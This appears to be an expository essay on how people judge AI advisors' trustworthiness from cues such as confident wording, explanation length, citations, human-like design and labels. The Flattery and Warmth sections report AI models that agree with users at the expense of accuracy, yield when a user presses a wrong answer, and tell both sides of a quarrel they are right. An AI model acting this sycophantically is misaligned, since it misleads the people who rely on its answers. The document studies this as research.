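According to Schlicker and colleagues, a system has as many actual trustworthinesses as there are people assessing it. Each person can still be wrong about how trustworthy the system is for them, just as a customer can be wrong about whether a shoe fits their own foot. The patient with dark skin was mistaken about the classifier by her own standard. Similarly, judgments of Leo could be true or false once it was clear who was relying on him and for what.

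More strangely, users can make a system more trustworthy by expecting less of it. If the patient with dark skin lowers her standard from 90 to 75 percent, the classifier becomes trustworthy for her even though it detects no more melanomas than before. Schlicker and colleagues accept this, and point out that lowering a standard can be sensible for people who expect machines to be nearly perfect. But a company could also make its system more trustworthy by persuading customers to settle for less. Researchers can guard against this by recording people's standards before they see the system and by reporting the system's characteristics separately.

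Some standards are too vague to determine whether a system meets them. Schlicker and colleagues imagine Alice and Bob, who both want a system to be fair. Alice means that it should treat everyone equally, while Bob assumes without saying so that people who contribute more should receive more. They would think they agreed until the system had to divide something between them. If Bob had no definite idea of fairness, there would be no fact yet about whether the system met his standard.

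Labels can cause a similar misunderstanding, because each reader may assume that a system meets her own standards. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that any "trustworthy AI" label come with a summary of the standards behind it. If the label on the skin-cancer program gave its accuracy for each skin tone, the patient with dark skin could see that the program didn't meet her standards.

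## Which cues people use with AI advisors

Suppose Ruth asks her bank's chatbot whether she would pay a penalty for withdrawing money from an annuity in its first year. In two seconds, it replies with four well-organized paragraphs, three links and a compliment on her careful planning. She doesn't know enough to check the answer, so any of these features might affect how much she believes it. Researchers have tested most of them, usually on single answers, which are much easier to score as right or wrong than an advisor's character.

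The models in these experiments range from GPT-3.5, now several generations old, to GPT-5.4-mini. Findings about how people respond to a long or friendly answer will probably last longer than findings about how often a model was wrong, which go out of date quickly.

### Confident wording and length

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the model's internal confidence, measured by the probability of the option it chose, with how confident people were in the answer when they saw only the model's explanation. The study used GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 for multiple-choice questions and a small version of GPT-4o for trivia. The 301 participants estimated the chance that each answer was right.

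In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one 75 to 78% of the time. Participants who read the ordinary explanations were more confident in the right one only 59 or 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On the multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated the models' accuracy. The internal confidence was a relevant cue in Funder's sense, but the explanations didn't make it available to participants.

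In a second experiment, the researchers had the models' answers worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure, regardless of the models' internal confidence. This made the wording useless as a cue, but participants were still more confident when it expressed more certainty. Their interpretation was sensible, since "I am not sure" ought to indicate lower confidence.

The researchers also varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations. Long ones had a median of 115 words and short ones 34, while the briefest versions gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. Participants believed long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than none. But long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants were more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the briefest versions, a difference that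 could be due to chance.

People may also take a fast answer as a sign of confidence. HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* describes an experiment by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming in which people watched humans or AI systems make decisions, and thought both were more confident when they responded quickly. A fast reply from Keller might at least mean that he has met the question before. A chatbot's speed depends partly on how busy the company's computers are, and a model that works through a problem before replying takes longer but may do better.

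### Explanations, links and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, began by watching 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. The participants paid attention to explanations, looked for sources and became suspicious when ChatGPT contradicted itself.

The researchers then tested these features with 308 people, using a fictional model called Theta. They had prepared Theta's answers with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity in the summer of 2024. Each participant answered eight hard two-choice questions, seeing Theta's answer to each one first. Four of Theta's answers were right and four were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation of up to 180 words, some with three links, some with both and some with neither.

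| What came with Theta's answer | Followed it when it was right | Followed it when it was wrong | Participants' own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages the scores for right and wrong answers, so someone who always copied Theta would score 50 percent. In the first row, participants followed wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

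Explanations made people follow Theta more, whether it was right or wrong. They also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta was right and gave no links, 71 percent of participants would have asked one after seeing only the answer, compared with 28 percent after also seeing an explanation. The figures for wrong answers were similar. An explanation can therefore discourage the questions that would expose a mistake, just as a confident advisor discouraged people from paying for feedback in the weight-guessing experiment.

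Contradictions were a better cue. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the 12 for right answers did, which gives a correlation of about .38 between contradiction and error. In one, the AI stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. Participants followed the self-contradictory answers 70 percent of the time and the other wrong answers that came with explanations 83 percent of the time. So the cue had some effect, but most people either missed it or didn't think it mattered. Because only three explanations contradicted themselves, some of the difference may come from the questions.

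People respond to citations even when the citations have nothing to do with the answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions in March 2024 and rated their trust in every answer. Some saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. Part of the group saw citations taken at random from other people's questions.

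Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, but relevant citations earned more trust than random ones. Five citations earned no more trust than one. Each citation appeared only as a number until the participant pointed at it to see the web address, so the difference between relevant and random citations presumably came from people who checked. Participants checked citations in fewer than 10 percent of the answers that had them.

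People who checked also reported less trust. Ding and colleagues take checking as a sign of distrust, since we tend not to monitor those we trust. But finding an irrelevant address could also have caused the distrust, and the correlation fits either explanation.

Even the relevant citations weren't the source of ChatGPT's answer. The researchers found them afterward by searching the web for pages that matched the answer, so they were weaker evidence than they looked.

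### Names, faces and typing

Critics of human-like design worry that features such as a name will make people trust a chatbot more without making it more knowledgeable. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*. They had 2,400 people in six countries chat with GPT-4o for a few minutes about everyday topics such as food. The most human-like version had a human emoji and a name such as Alex, used slang, varied its response time and asked friendly follow-up questions. The least human-like version had a robot emoji and stuck to facts.

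People rated the first version as more human, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and sent it more messages. Afterward they played a trust game in which they could entrust the chatbot with up to 100 points. They gave the two versions almost exactly the same amount, and Bayes factors across comparisons favored no difference by between 12 and 35 to 1. Participants hadn't rated the human-like version as more competent, which may be why they didn't trust it more.

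These averages may hide differences between countries. Brazilians reported more trust in human-like versions, while Japanese participants reported less trust in one that looked human but wasn't especially warm. Each country had only about 100 people per version, so these results are tentative. A conversation about cooking also gives people little reason to worry about trust, so Ruth may respond differently when she asks about her savings.

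Smaller experiments have found some effects on ratings. In *Tricking into Trusting?*, a study of 617 participants, Krämer, Lamia and colleagues (2025) varied whether ChatGPT appeared to type its answers and whether it addressed people personally. The typing raised ratings of benevolence, though it is probably not a valid cue to whether a system means well. *Trusting Generative AI-based Conversational Agents* (Bliss and Flatten, 2025), a study of 490 people, found that human-like features and transparency each increased trust, but that combining them could reduce it.

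People's answers about these cues also depend on how researchers ask. In an earlier survey by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 75 percent of 1,100 people in ten countries rated GPT-4o as at least somewhat conscious when asked about consciousness directly. When the researchers asked only what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5 percent mentioned consciousness. About a third mentioned how the conversation flowed, and 22 percent response speed.

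### Warmth

Warmth might reasonably count as weak evidence of benevolence in people, but in a language model it can be a sign of lower accuracy. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher rewrote the replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer without changing their content, then trained five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1, on the new replies.

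On average, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions and 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. Two models that the researchers trained in the same way to be cold did about as well as the originals or better, so the training procedure alone doesn't explain the increase.

To compare this with other cues, suppose the original models are wrong 20 percent of the time and the warm ones 27.4 percent, and a user sees equally many answers from each. Warmth then correlates about −.09 with being right, which makes it a weak cue, and it applies only to versions of the same model. Among products on the market, the warmest chatbot could be the most accurate if its developer is good at building both warmth and accuracy.

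The relationship also differs between models. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) reports an experiment in which 13 models played characters who varied in agreeableness. In nine of the models, the more agreeable characters were more sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. The correlation was .87 for one Llama model but −.48 for GPT-OSS 20B, whose more agreeable characters were less sycophantic. A user who learned from the Llama model to distrust agreeableness would misjudge GPT-OSS 20B.

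### Flattery

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured both how valid a cue flattery is and how people weigh it. They gave GPT-5.4-mini three sets of instructions and compared the results with those from the same model without instructions. One set told it to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, another to be supportive and criticize gently, and the third to agree with the user even if that made its answers less accurate.

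| Instructions | Right when nobody argued | Right after a user pressed a wrong answer | Took both sides of the same quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 53.0% | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| None | 54.3% | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Supportive | 53.6% | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Always agree | 53.6% | 8.7% | 62.7% |

The first two columns come from different sets of questions, so only the differences within each column matter. For the last column, the researchers described a quarrel to the model once from each person's side and counted how often it told both people they weren't in the wrong.

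The four versions respond almost identically to neutral questions, just as extraverts and introverts behave alike on the bus in Funder's example. They differ noticeably only when someone disagrees with them, so a user who asks only neutral questions will never discover that her chatbot gives in under pressure.

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people talk with one of the versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should be standard. On a five-point scale, people rated their trust in the accuracy-first version at 3.73 on average, compared with 4.26 for the model without special instructions. They also found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than any other. People trusted the two flattering versions no more than the uninstructed model, perhaps because that model already flattered them a good deal.

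So people had less trust in the version that best withstood pressure. But participants were discussing opinions, which have no correct answers, so they had little opportunity to see its advantage. The instructions had changed its tone as well as how often it agreed, and people may have disliked the tone. In a separate study, 198 people used the versions for feedback on emails, and the quality of their final drafts didn't differ noticeably between versions.

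Other experiments suggest that people prefer models that flatter them to models that don't. In two studies in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated flattering responses 9 percent higher in quality and said they were 13 percent more likely to use the model again. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments in which people considered agreeable models less biased and, after using them, thought themselves more intelligent than average. These findings are compatible with Naveed and Fain's if trust falls when a model flatters less than people are used to, but hardly rises when it flatters more.

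Ruth can still learn something from a chatbot that flatters her. Suppose she thinks her plan is as likely to be good as bad, and the chatbot approves 90 of every 100 good plans and 70 of every 100 bad ones. If it approves, the chance that her plan is good rises only from 50 to 56 percent (90 out of 160). If it objects, the chance falls to 25 percent (10 out of 40). Its objection is far more informative than its approval, but people may trust the chatbot less for objecting.

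### Labels and makers

Labels tell people who or what wrote an answer, or how trustworthy a product is. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), people trusted health information written by a language model more than information written by human professionals, but they trusted information less when it was labeled as coming from AI.

The word "human" may make the difference by raising trust. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) compares trust in commenters with different source labels or none. Trust averaged 3.69 for commenters labeled human, 2.93 for those labeled AI, and 2.83 for those without a label, so the AI label did not detectably lower trust compared with no label. Labels for work by both humans and AI fell in between, with higher trust when the human was listed first.

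Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, presented 100 people with fictional smart refrigerators and voice assistants from fictional brands, some with a traffic-light label for trustworthiness. Trust rose steadily from red to yellow to green, although participants knew only roughly what the colors meant. Advertising slogans didn't affect trust. The labels also didn't change people's opinions of the brands, so a company with one red-labeled product might not lose much goodwill.

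People rated products without a label about the same as those with a yellow one. Pfeuffer (2025), *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, reports the same result from an earlier experiment with 102 people and data security labels. A middling guess is reasonable if a missing label means nothing, as in these experiments, although Pfeuffer considers it unjustified. The same guess would be a mistake if companies could choose whether to display their labels. For example, if 90 products divide equally into red, yellow and green, and all the green ones and half of the yellow ones carry labels, 30 of the 45 products without a label are red.

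Pfeuffer cites a finding that people also trust AI from universities and research institutions more than AI from private companies. Neither labeling experiment can show whether a maker or a label deserves trust, because a fictional refrigerator has no actual trustworthiness to compare with the ratings.

### Mistakes that people see

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people who had watched a statistical formula make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform a human. They called this algorithm aversion. Four years later, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, which they called algorithm appreciation. The two findings are compatible, because people in the later experiments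 generally hadn't watched the algorithm make mistakes.

A single mistake is quite informative. Suppose Ruth thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be good, meaning right 95 percent of the time, or poor, meaning right 80 percent of the time. After five right answers, the chance that it is good rises from 50 to 70 percent. If its first answer is wrong instead, the chance falls to 20 percent. People who lose faith in an algorithm after one mistake may therefore be reasoning well about it. The participants in the 2015 study erred by turning to a human who made more mistakes.

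Chatbots seem to lose less trust than those formulas did when they make mistakes. The University of Maryland's *Rethinking the "Charisma Trap" in Human-AI Interaction* describes a study where many participants trusted a chatbot more after using it than before, even though it had made a mistake. One reason may be that participants in the 2015 experiments saw how each forecast turned out, whereas Ruth won't learn whether the chatbot was right about the penalty until she tries to withdraw her money. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) also cites evidence that people notice more readily whether a model's answers are consistent than whether they are correct.

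The timing of a mistake may also matter, but the evidence conflicts. In some research on automation, early errors seem to reduce trust more than later ones, while in experiments with robots, a failure at the end of a task reduced trust more than one at the beginning.

The recent comparisons of human and AI sources don't settle whether aversion or appreciation is now more common, because they measured trust ratings rather than weight of advice. Someone might rate a chatbot below a human and still copy its answer. In Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time.

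### Fluency without effort

Detail is some evidence that a human advisor knows the subject. An advisor who knows little about annuities would have to work to invent consistent details, while one who understands them can just describe them.

A language model can easily justify a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues produced explanations for wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the justification for right answers at 5.52 and for wrong answers at 5.51 when neither came with links. The ratings show that people noticed and valued the explanations, but that the explanations didn't help them tell which answers were right.

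Training may have made this worse. Developers commonly train models on people's preferences between answers, and Kim and colleagues cite research showing that people prefer longer ones. Models then write longer answers because people reward them, much as the advisors bought frames for their codes of ethics once clients looked for them. Chatbots can also make cues from human advisors less valid. If Keller has a chatbot write his letters, Ruth can't judge from their polish how well he understands her finances.

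Fluency may become more useful for choosing between models as they improve, because better models tend to write better and know more. Suppose an old chatbot writes clumsily and is right 60 percent of the time, while a new one writes smoothly and is right 90 percent of the time. A user would do well to choose the smoother one. But fluency won't help the user decide which of the new chatbot's answers to doubt, because the 10 percent that are wrong are written as smoothly as the rest.

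There is a little evidence that longer answers are better even when they come from the same model. After allowing for differences between models and tasks, Ibrahim and colleagues found that each additional 100 characters was associated with an error rate 0.32 percentage points lower. An answer 500 characters longer would be wrong about 1.6 percentage points less often. A user who notices length is likely to give it more weight than such a small difference justifies.

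To test the objection properly, researchers would need to give several generations of models questions with known answers. People who don't know which answers are right would rate each one for fluency and detail, and the researchers would correlate these ratings with correctness separately for each model. If the correlations rise from one generation to the next, fluency is becoming a better guide to individual answers. If fluency predicts correctness only when the models are pooled, it helps people choose between chatbots but not judge which of a chatbot's answers to believe.

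The lens model equation could then show whether users give these cues the right weight. *Represented but misread* (2026) applies the equation to language models judging whether reviews were truthful. Length and detail correlated only .03 with truthfulness, yet after the final stages of training, all the models treated long, detailed reviews as truthful. They ignored the best single cue, first-person pronouns, which correlated −.33 with truthfulness. Several models had matching indices between −.49 and −.61, so they weighted the cues roughly backward. So Ruth should probably not ask a chatbot which of Keller's online reviews are genuine.

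### Helping people tell right answers from wrong ones

Lowering people's trust in a chatbot is easier than lowering their trust in only its wrong answers. Suppose a chatbot is right 80 times in 100, and Ruth accepts 90 percent of both its right and its wrong answers. She accepts 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones. If a frightening warning halves her acceptance of everything, she avoids 9 wrong answers but gives up 36 right ones. If some other change halved only her acceptance of wrong answers, she would avoid the same 9 mistakes and still accept all 72 right answers.

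By this standard, shortening the explanations and making the models say they were unsure regardless of their internal confidence only lowered trust in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment. Labels that attribute an answer to AI seem likely to have the same weakness, since they look the same on right and wrong answers.

Lower trust doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. When participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments rejected the model's answer and chose their own, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions. Most participants knew little about the topics, so they had no better answers to give.

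Steyvers and colleagues simulated wording that matched the model's internal confidence by keeping only the cases in which the wording happened to be sure when that confidence was high, somewhat sure when it was moderate and unsure when it was low. In these cases, participants' confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy and distinguished better between right and wrong answers. Their own answers didn't improve, again probably because they had no other source of knowledge. Ruth could do more with a warning of low confidence, because she can call the insurance company.

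This remedy is limited because the model's internal confidence was higher for the right answer only about three times in four. Wording that matched that confidence perfectly would be no more reliable a cue. The developer also has to be willing to let its model express uncertainty, and people gave less credence to models that did.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, when answers came without an explanation, adding links raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. No other feature they varied moved acceptance of right and wrong answers in opposite directions. The links led to real and mostly accurate pages, whereas Ding and colleagues' random citations increased trust even though they gave people nothing to check. Links are therefore useful mainly because people can open them, but 189 of Kim and colleagues' 308 participants never did. When Theta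 was wrong, participants who opened a link got the question right 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had links but didn't open them. More careful participants may have been more likely to click, so opening links may explain only part of the difference.

Kim and colleagues also suggest that systems should highlight contradictions in their own answers. This should mostly affect wrong answers, provided that contradictions are as rare in right answers as they were in the experiment. Highlighting would address a failure of detection, which few of the other remedies do. Schlicker and colleagues place relevance and availability on the system's side of a judgment, and detection and utilization on the user's side. Most designers have worked on the system's side.

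Researchers who test such remedies also need to measure distrust separately. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) tested the most widely used questionnaire on trust in automation on 1,485 people, who watched both trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems. Its 12 items are supposed to form a single scale, but the answers fit two scales better, one for trust and one for distrust. This supports Visser and colleagues' proposal that a person can have high trust and high distrust at the same time. A warning might make Ruth more watchful without making her expect less of the chatbot, and a single score might not show that.

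Until the bank redesigns its chatbot, Ruth can ask about the penalty without mentioning which answer she hopes for, so that the chatbot has less to agree with. Then she can open one of the three links and look for the sentence about first-year withdrawals. If the page describes a different company's annuity, she should call the insurer before she signs.
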